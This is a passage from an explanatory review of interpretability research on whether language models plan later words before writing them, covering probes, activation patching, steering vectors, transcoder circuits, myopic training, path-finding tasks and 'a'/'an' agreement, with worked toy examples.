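# Do Language and Image Models Plan Their Output Before Choosing Words or Details?

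## What planning before word choice means and how it is tested

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Yet the text often has a structure that spans many tokens, such as a second line of verse that rhymes with the first, or an article that agrees with a noun still to come. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, ask whether the model selects the later part before it produces the words leading up to it. The same question arises for image diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture over many steps and may fix the layout before the details.

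Describing models as "planning" compares them to human speakers, who use various strategies to plan their words ahead. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) starts from psychological research on these strategies, including a 2002 study by Ferreira and Swets of speakers who had to work out a sum to complete their sentences. People plan their words even though their general capacity for planning is limited, and a model might likewise prepare for a rhyme but be poor at planning a project. The analogy is a reason to look for planning inside models, but it is not evidence that they plan.

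### How a transformer writes

The language models in these studies are transformers. A transformer converts each token of the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) writes it as $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i}$ for layer $\ell$ and position $i$.

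Each layer has two main components. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) processes information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Both add their results to a running sum called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software running the model picks the most probable token, or samples one according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

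Each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The hidden states at earlier positions therefore don't change once the model has computed them, and every new token has access to them. This gives the model a memory besides the visible words. For example, the hidden state at the end of a line can contain information that the line itself does not.

Ma and Rui use a couplet to show why readers cannot tell from the finished text whether a model planned it. The first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the second is "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The model may form a representation of "night" at the line break, which later positions draw on through attention as it writes the second line. Or it may improvise, writing "and hoped that dawn would end the" without having chosen a rhyme. In that case, attention retrieves the sound of "fright" only at the last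 word, where the sound and the sense of the line together favour "night". The model writes one token at a time under both mechanisms, and both can produce the same couplet. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation when they examined a couplet by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they found signs of planning.

Kambhampati and colleagues made a general argument against this kind of planning in 2024: a system that spends constant time on each token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues accept that this applies naturally to plans hidden in activations, but reply that simpler, heuristic planning remains plausible. They argue that rhyme and rhythm need no more than that, since earlier poetry generators managed them with relatively simple tools. This narrow reply seems right, because a limit on computation per token restricts how elaborate a plan can be, but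 holding one rhyme word in a hidden state requires very little computation.

### Forward and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the strictest definition. Given $n$ tokens of input, a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a planned token or concept $t$ that meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, requires the representation to cause the model to output $t$ at some position $n + k$, where $k > 1$. This excludes the next token, which any language model must represent to write it. The second, backward planning, requires the same representation to cause the model to output a context that licenses $t$, meaning words that make $t$ fit when it appears.

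Hanna and Ameisen use a deliberately trivial example to show that future tokens can be perfectly predictable without any plan, so predicting them is not enough to show planning. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a suitable tool could probably predict from the hidden state at "6" that the number three places later will be 12, because 12 follows from 6 by a fixed rule. The model doesn't need to represent 12 as a goal or produce 8 and 10 in order to reach it.

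Their other example meets the first condition but probably not the second. Given "The capital of Texas", a model continues with "is" and then "Austin". It may well have a representation of Austin already at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This would be forward planning. Backward planning would also require the representation of Austin to cause the word "is", which is unlikely because a model can predict "is" after "The capital of Texas" without knowing the capital. In "Someone who handles financial records is", by contrast, the choice of "an" over "a" depends on the coming "accountant".

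Maar and colleagues classify planning somewhat differently. In forward planning, a model creates representations at earlier positions that encode properties of the goal tokens. In backward planning, it uses those representations to generate the tokens in between. Planning is implicit when the representations are hidden activations and explicit when they are part of the output, as in a written outline. Planning is successful when the representations causally contribute to the goal tokens and the intermediate tokens make those goal tokens more likely.

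The two sets of definitions agree on most cases but differ in two ways that affect how to interpret results. Under Maar and colleagues' basic definition, a representation that merely encodes a coming rhyme counts as forward planning, while Hanna and Ameisen would also ask for proof that it affects the output. Maar and colleagues' definition also covers properties of the goal, so a plan to end on any word in "-ight" qualifies even if the model has not chosen "night". From here on, forward planning requires a causal effect on the output, and the goal may be a word, an idea or a rhyme sound.

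Some papers use "planning" far more loosely. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) asks models to generate random samples and measures how much of the variance in future tokens the current hidden states explain. It treats any positive share as a sign of planning. The share falls steeply for tokens further ahead and rises as the context fills up, to nearly 0.8 for a Llama model and close to 1.0 for a Qwen model. By the standard of the counting example, these figures show only that future tokens are predictable, since they would also rise if the sequence became more regular, whether or not the model had a plan.

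### What a probe can show

The simplest instrument for looking inside a model is the linear probe, a small classifier that receives a hidden state and tries to name some property of the text. Researchers run the model on many inputs, store its hidden states at a chosen position and layer, and train the probe to predict, for example, the rhyme word that the model went on to write. The language model itself does not change. The probe that Ma and Rui use has the form

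$$f(\mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

Here $W$ contains one row of weights for each possible answer, and $\mathbf{b}$ contains one constant for each. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

As a toy example, let the hidden state be $\mathbf{h} = (2, 1)$, with two numbers instead of the thousands in a real one. The possible answers are the rhyme sounds "-ight", with weights $(1, 0)$, and "-ain", with weights $(0, 1)$, and both constants are zero. The scores are then 2 and 1. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the probe gives "-ight" a probability of $7.39 / 10.11$, or about 73 per cent, and "-ain" about 27 per cent.

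A probe that does well on texts outside its training set shows that the information is present in the hidden state and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training models on tasks that did or did not require a given linguistic property, such as the tense of a verb or the number of its subject. Their probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases, which shows that a model can encode information its task does not require.

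In a rhyming couplet, if attention at the line break draws heavily on the last word of the first line, the hidden state at the line break will encode the rhyme sound, and a probe will find it there. Ma and Rui point out that this information could have accumulated passively, with no later computation using it. Flexible probes have the added weakness that they can memorise their training labels.

Good controls can rule out the possibility that a probe would succeed anywhere. Ma and Rui trained the same kind of probe on ordinary text and found that accuracy fell with distance, until at eight tokens ahead it was no better than a guess from word frequencies. They also compared positions within the couplet, and used the term "planning-compatible representation" only where the future rhyme was much easier to decode than elsewhere. These controls don't show whether the model depends on what the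 probe found. Testing that requires changing the hidden state and observing the output.

### Patching and steering

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with a hidden state from another run. For example, a researcher runs the model on a line ending in "fright" and on another ending in "pain". During the "fright" run, the researcher replaces the hidden state at one position and layer with the one from the "pain" run, then lets the model continue generating. If the next line now tends to end in words like "rain", the substituted state carried information that the model uses. Ma and Rui call a position and layer where this works a "causally active planning site".

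Information that can be decoded from a model may have little effect on its output. Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each of three families, but patching there substantially redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B.

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in a test on stories. They gave models the opening sentences of 1,000 short children's stories and asked them to continue each with one sentence that introduces a new animal. They kept the stories in which one of the four most common animals appeared, and trained a probe (here a small network with one hidden layer) to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. They measured the probe's accuracy by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The probe scored 0.6 to 0.7 on Llama-3 8B in every layer but the first, near 0.6 on Qwen3 8B and 32B,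 and below 0.5 on the other models.

They then replaced the hidden states at that last token, in all layers at once, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The output switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases for every model tested. In most cases the animal did not change. Hanna and Ameisen also observe that in sentences such as one about a "small, curious fox", the earlier words do not prepare for a particular animal, since many animals are small and curious.

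This is good evidence that the decodable information had little effect at that position, but weaker evidence that the model had no plan. Later positions draw on the patched token through attention, but also on the rest of the prompt, which the experiment did not change. A choice of animal that is spread over several positions, or that follows directly from the words of the story, would survive the exchange. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features might need to be changed together, and Llama-3 8B did respond more strongly than the other models.

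A successful patch is not always evidence of planning. Swapping the hidden state at the word "fright" in an early layer is nearly the same as swapping the word itself, so even an improvising model would change its rhyme. The change is stronger evidence when the patch is made at a position such as the line break, where the text is identical in both runs. Even there, the patch swaps the whole hidden state, including information about any other differences between the two prompts.

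A steering vector is more selective. It is a direction in the space of hidden states that stands for one change, for instance from "-ight" to "-ain", and the researcher adds it to the hidden state while the model runs. The usual recipe is a difference between two averages:

$$\mathbf{s}_{1 \to 2} = m\,(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_2 - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_1)$$

The averages $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_1$ and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_2$ run over the hidden states at the same layer and position for two groups of prompts, and $m$ sets the strength. Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to single lines, though not anything that differs systematically between the groups. Maar and colleagues set $m$ to 1.5. (Their printed formula has sums where their text describes averages. With 85 training lines for each rhyme sound, sums would make the vector 85 times as long.)

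In the same toy case, suppose two lines ending in "-ight" give the hidden states $(2, 1)$ and $(4, 1)$, which average $(3, 1)$, and two lines ending in "-ain" give $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 4)$, which average $(1, 3)$. Subtracting the first average from the second gives $(-2, 2)$, and multiplying by 1.5 gives a steering vector of $(-3, 3)$. Adding this vector to the first "-ight" state changes it from $(2, 1)$ to $(-1, 4)$. The earlier probe would now assign "-ain" a probability of over 99 per cent, but we would still need to see the model's next line to know whether the change affects what it writes.

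Maar and colleagues apply the vector at a single token before the second line begins, then let the model write freely. They can then test for backward planning by checking whether the words before the rhyme also change and lead more naturally to the new ending. Patching allows the same check. For each model and pair of rhymes, they keep the layer and position where steering has the greatest intended effect, so their results show the best place to intervene but provide less information about how widely the plan is spread.

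### Features and the circuits between them

Patching and steering locate an influence but say little about the steps between a plan and the words that follow from it. To trace those steps, researchers need units smaller than a hidden state and easier to interpret than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder supplies them. It is an auxiliary network that imitates one MLP of the language model. Hanna and Ameisen write it as

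$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}' = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is what enters the MLP, $f$ is a simple non-linear function and $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}'$ approximates what comes out. Training pushes the approximation towards the true output and at the same time keeps $\mathbf{z}$ sparse, so that most of its entries are zero on any given input. The entries are the features. There are 163,840 of them in each transcoder that Hanna and Ameisen use, and ideally each responds to one concept. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and at the tokens that it makes more or less likely.

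Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer variant, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They replace the MLPs with these features to build a replacement model, then draw a graph of it for one prompt at a time. The graph's nodes include the active features, the input tokens and the candidate output tokens. The weight of a connection is the source feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its link to the target, so a feature active at 3 with a link of 0.4 adds 1.2 to the target's input. These contributions add up exactly to the target's input because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their values on that prompt. They then prune the graph, which typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.

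Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the method with an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which, together with features for "capital", promoted "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Each intermediate step in such a graph is a prediction that an edit can confirm or refute. For planning, a graph could show a feature for a future word influencing the words that come before it, as the backward condition requires.

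The test on the original model is necessary because the graph describes the replacement. Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only half of a varied set of prompts. Correction terms make the outputs match for any single prompt, but the two models may still produce that output in different ways. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also shows what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. This is a considerable omission for studying planning, since the model would use attention to retrieve a stored plan when choosing a later word. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

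### Edits that create behaviour

Every causal method assumes that the edited hidden state resembles one the model could have reached on its own. In the toy case, the steered state was $(-1, 4)$, although the first number stayed at 1 or above in all four lines. Real experiments often go further. Hanna and Ameisen multiply features by 5 in some tests and by 7 or −3 in others. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that earlier work used multipliers as high as 15.

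Even modest edits can push hidden states outside their natural range. Grant and colleagues give the example of hidden states that fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of a state at $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of a state at $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. They also measured three common techniques, including mean-difference edits, and found edited states that departed from the natural distribution. This is often harmless, because the difference doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious when the edit activates a hidden pathway, so that the model gives the expected answer through a computation it never uses on ordinary text.

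Makelov and colleagues showed that editing part of a hidden state can change the output even when the model does not normally use the edited information, and that this is easy to overlook. For example, one component of the state may vary with the rhyme but affect nothing later, while a second, dormant component could change the output but has the same value on all natural inputs. An edit along a direction that mixes the two carries the variation of the first into the second, which changes the output. Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching the whole state avoids the problem because the dormant component then keeps its usual value.

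It remains uncertain how common the problem is in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted silent pathways in four language models and ran 1.4 million edits on them. The riskiest edits were those that an algorithm had optimised to produce a given answer. On a task about "he" and "she", where the planted pathways caused visibly unusual activity in single neurons, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful optimised edits worked mainly through those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, they found signs of unnatural routes in at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of successful edits of one specially restricted kind were suspect on a grammar task. Their detector is unreliable when each neuron stays within its normal range, so the low figures do not rule out the problem.

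Experimenters can measure how far an edit moves a model's hidden states from their original values. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edited states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long, much like the natural variation between prompts. Closeness alone is weak evidence that an edit works through the model's normal pathway, because in Liu and Chen's "he" and "she" task, the edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than the other edits. Comparing edits at different positions is more informative. In the confidence experiments, edits disturbed the hidden states to a similar degree at every position tested, but they affected the output at only one token position, which general disruption would not explain.

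## Whether next-word training makes models prepare for later words

Developers train a language model on existing text. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training software computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to reduce the loss. Each loss concerns a single token, so training does not directly reward planning. But the model can use hidden states from earlier positions when it predicts later tokens, so it could reduce its later losses by storing useful information in advance.

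### Several tokens in one hidden state

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) looked for information about later words in the hidden states of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to favour "New", but it may also contain information about "York".

Pal and colleagues trained linear models on hidden states from 100,000 token positions to predict the later token. They also used a form of activation patching, copying the hidden state into a run on an unrelated prompt to see whether GPT-J would produce the words from the original run. GPT-J produced few of those words with generic prompts such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", so they trained an artificial prompt for each layer, made of ten vectors instead of real words, to make it produce as many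 as possible.

The trained prompt recovered the token after next in more than 48 per cent of cases, compared with 20.1 per cent for a baseline that used only counts of word pairs. It worked best at layer 14, where the linear models were right about 25 per cent of the time. Tokens beyond the next one were easiest to recover from the middle layers, while the next token was easiest to recover from the last layer.

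The 48 per cent figure probably overstates what one hidden state contains. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy was 95 per cent where the model was more than 90 per cent confident of the next token, but 26 per cent where its confidence was below 30 per cent. The formula for the trained-prompt method also includes the intervening tokens in the second run, so the model has "New" as input when it predicts "York". The linear models did not receive these tokens, and their accuracy was only about five points above the word-pair baseline.

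### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Even if a hidden state contains "York", the model may not have prepared it for later use. A representation of New York City that helps to predict "New" also helps to predict "York". In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this explanation breadcrumbs: the features most useful for predicting the next token also happen to be useful later. Their alternative is pre-caching, in which the model computes something at the current position because it will help later, even if it is irrelevant to the next token.

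To separate the two, they changed how the model learns. Training software reduces the loss by following its gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight. A transformer uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position, but we can imagine that position $i$ has its own copy, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ of a text with $n$ positions, the gradient of the total loss $\ell$ is

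$$\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve each position's own prediction. The terms with $j > i$ encourage pre-caching, because they change the computation at position $i$ to improve a later prediction. A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second.

Myopic training deletes the terms with $j > i$. At later positions, the model can still use earlier hidden states through attention, and can learn to use them better, but the losses at those positions no longer affect how it computes the earlier states. Any help that a myopic model gets from earlier positions must therefore come from breadcrumbs. Wu and colleagues define the myopia gap as the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model of the same design can reach. In practice, they estimate it by training one model each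 way and subtracting the losses. A large gap means the model needs pre-caching to do well on that kind of data.

They first built a task in which pre-caching should help. Each position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The model must output

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the answer is the current number. When it is on, the answer is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. The value $\sin(10x_n)$ is therefore not useful at position $n$, but it may be useful at any of the next ten positions. A two-layer model can compute each sine in its first layer as the number arrives, then add the stored values in its second. Without stored values, it would have to compute ten sines in a single layer.

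Wu and colleagues report the loss divided by $p$. On this scale, a model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic models did little better than always answering zero, and at $p = 1$ no better at all. The most striking result is at $p = 0.01$, where the ordinary model still learned to compute each sine even though the chance that no later position would use it was $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 per cent. Linear probes recovered $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ after the first layer. A linear probe could not have computed this value from $x_n$, because the two have almost no linear relationship.

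The gap was much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the ordinary model gave the correct token about 13 per cent more probability on average (as a geometric mean). A model with no access to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Access to those positions therefore reduced the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93, or 94 per cent as much, with myopic training.

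The losses at different positions fit this explanation. The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a passage, where it could use all its computation to predict the next token, but it soon fell behind because it had computed nothing at earlier positions to help with later ones. To measure how much preparing for later tokens worsens the ordinary model's next-token predictions, Wu and colleagues trained another model to predict only the next token, using earlier hidden states from a frozen copy of the ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the effect was small.

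Larger models seem to depend more on pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between the ordinary and myopic versions grew with size. This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 comparison because the Pythia models had already had ordinary training rather than starting from scratch. The myopic versions may have kept some pre-caching from that training, which would make the gap too small. Or the short retraining may have disrupted the larger models more, which would make the gap grow with size even if larger models didn't depend more on pre-caching.

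The myopia gap also does not directly measure planning. The stored sines are intermediate results and do not represent any future output, so a model can pre-cache without planning a word. A myopic model might also learn to plan. When a poet has chosen the words of a line to lead up to "night", a model that already represents "night" can predict those words better, so the plan reduces the loss at the next token. Averaging over all tokens can hide effects at a few important positions. If a plan reduced the loss by 2 at one token in fifty, the average would change by only 0.04.

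### Why training can fail to teach planning

Ordinary training contains gradient terms that reward preparation, but a model may still not learn to look ahead. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) blame teacher forcing, the standard practice of showing the model the correct earlier tokens during training instead of its own output. If the model never learns to choose the right first step, a program that checks the output and backtracks cannot recover a good plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this problem from the common complaint that small errors accumulate as a model writes. With a 1 per cent chance of error per token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87 per cent, but the same program could repair such errors.

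Their example is a path-finding task on star-shaped graphs. Several arms lead out from a start node, and the model must write the path from the start to a goal at the end of one arm. Suppose the start is 7 and the arms are 7→3→12→40 and 7→25→8→61. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal, 61. The correct answer is 7, 25, 8, 61, and the only difficult token is 25. A model could find it by working backwards from 61 to 8 and from 8 to 25, then writing the path from the start.

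Teacher forcing makes the backward search unnecessary for most of the answer. Once the model is given the correct 25, it can find the connection that starts at 25 and copy the 8 without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The model learns this shortcut quickly, and after that only the first step after the start can train it to search backward.

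That step is hard to learn on its own because the model gets no credit for a partly correct search, and a single wrong operation usually gives the wrong node. With $|C|$ candidate operations at each of $l$ steps, there are $|C|^l$ possible sequences, or 100,000 for ten candidates and five steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn the task this way grows exponentially with the number of steps.

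They tested the argument on a small transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. After training on 200,000 graphs, the models reproduced the training answers perfectly. On new graphs with the same number and length of arms, they found the right path about $1/d$ of the time, where $d$ is the number of arms, which is no better than choosing an arm at random. When the experimenters supplied a randomly chosen first step, the models followed that arm to its end nearly 100 per cent of the time on most graphs, whether or not it led to the goal.

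Two changes to training confirmed that the models could do better. When the answer was written backwards from the goal, each node followed from the one before, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried teacherless training, which replaces the answer tokens in the model's input with a dummy token, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph. The models usually failed to learn this, but they succeeded on some of the easier graphs. In those cases they learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, as we would expect if they were working backwards.

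Later research supports the view that the training method matters, but the limits of teacher forcing remain uncertain. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that models reliably solved the task when trained with an objective that encourages them to look forwards and backwards along the sequence. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) treats the teacherless results as further evidence against teacher forcing, but notes that the method did not work consistently. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), GPT-style models can represent a solution, but it was still unknown whether they can learn one through teacher forcing.

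Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the problem extends to fiction. In a novel that presents a conflict, then a backstory, and then a resolution that depends on the backstory, the writer has to decide on the backstory first. A model could learn to write plausible resolutions from the text before them without learning to choose the backstory in advance. They did not test this and acknowledge that doing so would be difficult. The path-finding result does not transfer easily to rhyme, because choosing a rhyme word does not require a long chain of steps that is useless until every step is correct. A model can also learn from many simpler rhymes and common phrases.

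### How far ahead models look

The simplest way to measure a model's horizon is to test how far ahead a probe can predict its output. Ma and Rui did this on ordinary text, using the largest model they studied from each of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had the models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of varied text. For each layer and distance ahead, they trained a linear probe to predict the exact token, and counted a prediction as correct if the token was among the probe's top five guesses. The drop in accuracy to the word-frequency baseline at eight tokens ahead, mentioned earlier, occurred at every layer of all three models.

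The models may still have had information about text eight tokens ahead. The probe had to choose among at least 128,000 tokens, and for Qwen3-32B it had to learn more than 770 million weights from only 1,000 training passages, so it could easily miss information about rare words. A model might also have determined the topic or tone of the next sentence without determining its eighth word. Probes for properties of a whole response can test for that. Pal and colleagues' higher accuracy at short distances is consistent with this result, since they looked no more than three tokens past the next one and selected positions where the model was already predicting well.

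The horizon also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small GPT-style models on an artificial grammar and on path-finding. Instead of predicting particular tokens, they measured how much the hidden states of the prompt had in common with those at later output positions. They first trained a network to compress each group of hidden states into one of a limited number of codes. They then counted how often the codes occurred together and calculated their mutual information:

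$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $A$ is the code for the prompt and $B$ is the code for a later position. If each code has two equally likely values and the codes always match, knowing one removes all uncertainty about the other, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If the codes are independent, their mutual information is zero. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided each mutual information value by the largest in the same experiment, so the figures show how information changes with distance but not its absolute amount.

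On the grammar, mutual information was highest for the first generated token and about a fifth as high ten tokens later. On path-finding, it remained high along the whole path. For the shorter paths, which had two nodes between start and goal, the prompt's hidden states carried more information about the second node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models may be working backwards from the goal. But they point out that the connections in the prompt leave less uncertainty about the last step, which could produce the same result without backward search.

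Another of their tests gives better evidence that the models look ahead. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that did not reach the goal. On problems that models with ordinary training solved, their hidden states at the prompt revealed more about the correct path they did not take than about the decoy. The ratio was 7.6 on shorter paths and 1.45 on longer ones. The prompt describes both the untaken path and the decoy, which have no nodes in common, so storing the prompt alone should not favour the correct one. The models had apparently done some work to distinguish it from the decoy before writing the answer.

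The same experiments test multi-token prediction, a possible remedy for short-sighted training. During training, the model has several output components, each predicting a different upcoming token from the same hidden states. Because the loss includes tokens further ahead, training directly encourages the hidden states to represent them. At inference, the model still writes one token at a time.

Multi-token prediction had only a small effect on the horizon. Mutual information fell slightly more slowly over the first ten tokens on the grammar, and was slightly more even on the longer paths. Compared with next-token training, multi-token prediction raised accuracy on the longer paths from 60 to 85 per cent but lowered it on the shorter ones from 92 to 88 per cent. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the two methods did not differ consistently. The 60 per cent accuracy is also not proof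 that next-token training taught the model to search. If all three paths leave the start node separately, a model that picked one at random would choose a correct path two times in three.

How far ahead a model prepares can change as it writes, even within one task. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, 7- and 8-billion-parameter models produced lists of 60 random adult heights. The rise in predictability described earlier was for a number eight tokens ahead, the third number after the current one. The proposed explanation is that a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to the model and leaves it uncertain how to continue, but as the model's own output fills the context, the context becomes more familiar and the model commits to a plan.

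A second experiment tested the explanation by asking the models to continue a list of 64 numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. The models then continued a list containing only the 64 numbers they had generated. When the distribution's average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.91 after the original list and 9.39 after its own. Qwen's averaged 8.51 and 10.21, and none of its differences across seven such tests was statistically significant. The evidence for a benefit from self-generated text therefore comes mainly from Llama.

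The height results may only reflect lists that became more regular, since the models always chose the most probable token, which tends to make lists repetitive. The method could also exaggerate the effect. Each regression used only 69 lists to relate thousands of hidden-state values to one later number, and the study reports how well the regressions fitted those lists, not how well they predicted new ones. The study did not test free text.

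These horizons differ largely because the experiments measure different things. An exact word eight tokens ahead in ordinary prose is hard to predict because many continuations are possible, and each word the model writes rules some of them out. A node on a path, or the next number in a repetitive list, may already follow from the context. Mutual information between whole groups of hidden states can also detect broad similarities that a probe for one exact token would miss. The type of text matters even at similar distances. In Ma and Rui's comparison, the same kind of probe did far better on rhyming couplets than on ordinary prose, although the rhyme word also came about eight tokens after the line break on average.

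## Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

Choosing between "a" and "an" is the smallest case of backward planning. In the earlier example, "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" one step before it writes "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen tested this in Qwen-3, a family of open models, at five sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Their main task has 458 descriptions of professions and objects. They put a completed example before each one, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", because the models did not follow the pattern without it. Two other tasks use different kinds of agreement. In "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to choose "is" or "are" before it writes the number. In 411 Spanish descriptions, it has to choose "el" or "la" to match the gender of the noun that follows, such as "pulpo" (octopus).

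### Larger models agree more often

Of the 458 English descriptions, 353 call for "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy would be misleading, so Hanna and Ameisen measured recall for each article separately. Recall for "an" is the share of descriptions needing "an" for which the model chose it.

Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a". For "an", the 0.6B and 1.7B models scored zero because they always wrote "a". Recall rose through the 4B and 8B models and passed 0.8 only at 14B. Results on the verb task were similar. All the models could produce "are", but those below 8B mostly failed to produce "is". The 8B and 14B models made no errors.

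The small models failed on "is" even though they could do the subtraction, because they did not use the result to choose the verb. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number. When given the wrong verb, the smaller models still wrote the right number almost every time, which produced sentences like "there are 1 dog". After a wrong "is", however, the 14B model and a 32B model tended to write "1" whatever the correct answer was.

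The case of "an" is less clear. When given the correct article, models with more than 4B parameters produced the intended noun more than 80 per cent of the time. Smaller models did so less often, even though "an" is itself a hint, so some of their errors may come from not finding the noun at all.

Training matters as well as size. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, had higher recall for "an" than the instruction-tuned versions from 1.7B upwards, but did much worse on "is". Hanna and Ameisen think this is because the article task resembles ordinary text, while instruction tuning heavily emphasizes mathematics.

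### From "accountant" to "an"

Because a correct article does not show how the model chose it, Hanna and Ameisen traced the features active at "is", the last word of the prompt. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "accountant" as output, which in turn activate features that promote "an". The noun features seem to just represent the word and are not specific to planning.

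Hanna and Ameisen then tested the noun features on the whole set of descriptions. A program searched the features that were active at "is". It selected a feature if it promoted the expected noun or its opening letters, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. They set the selected features to zero where a model had chosen the correct article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

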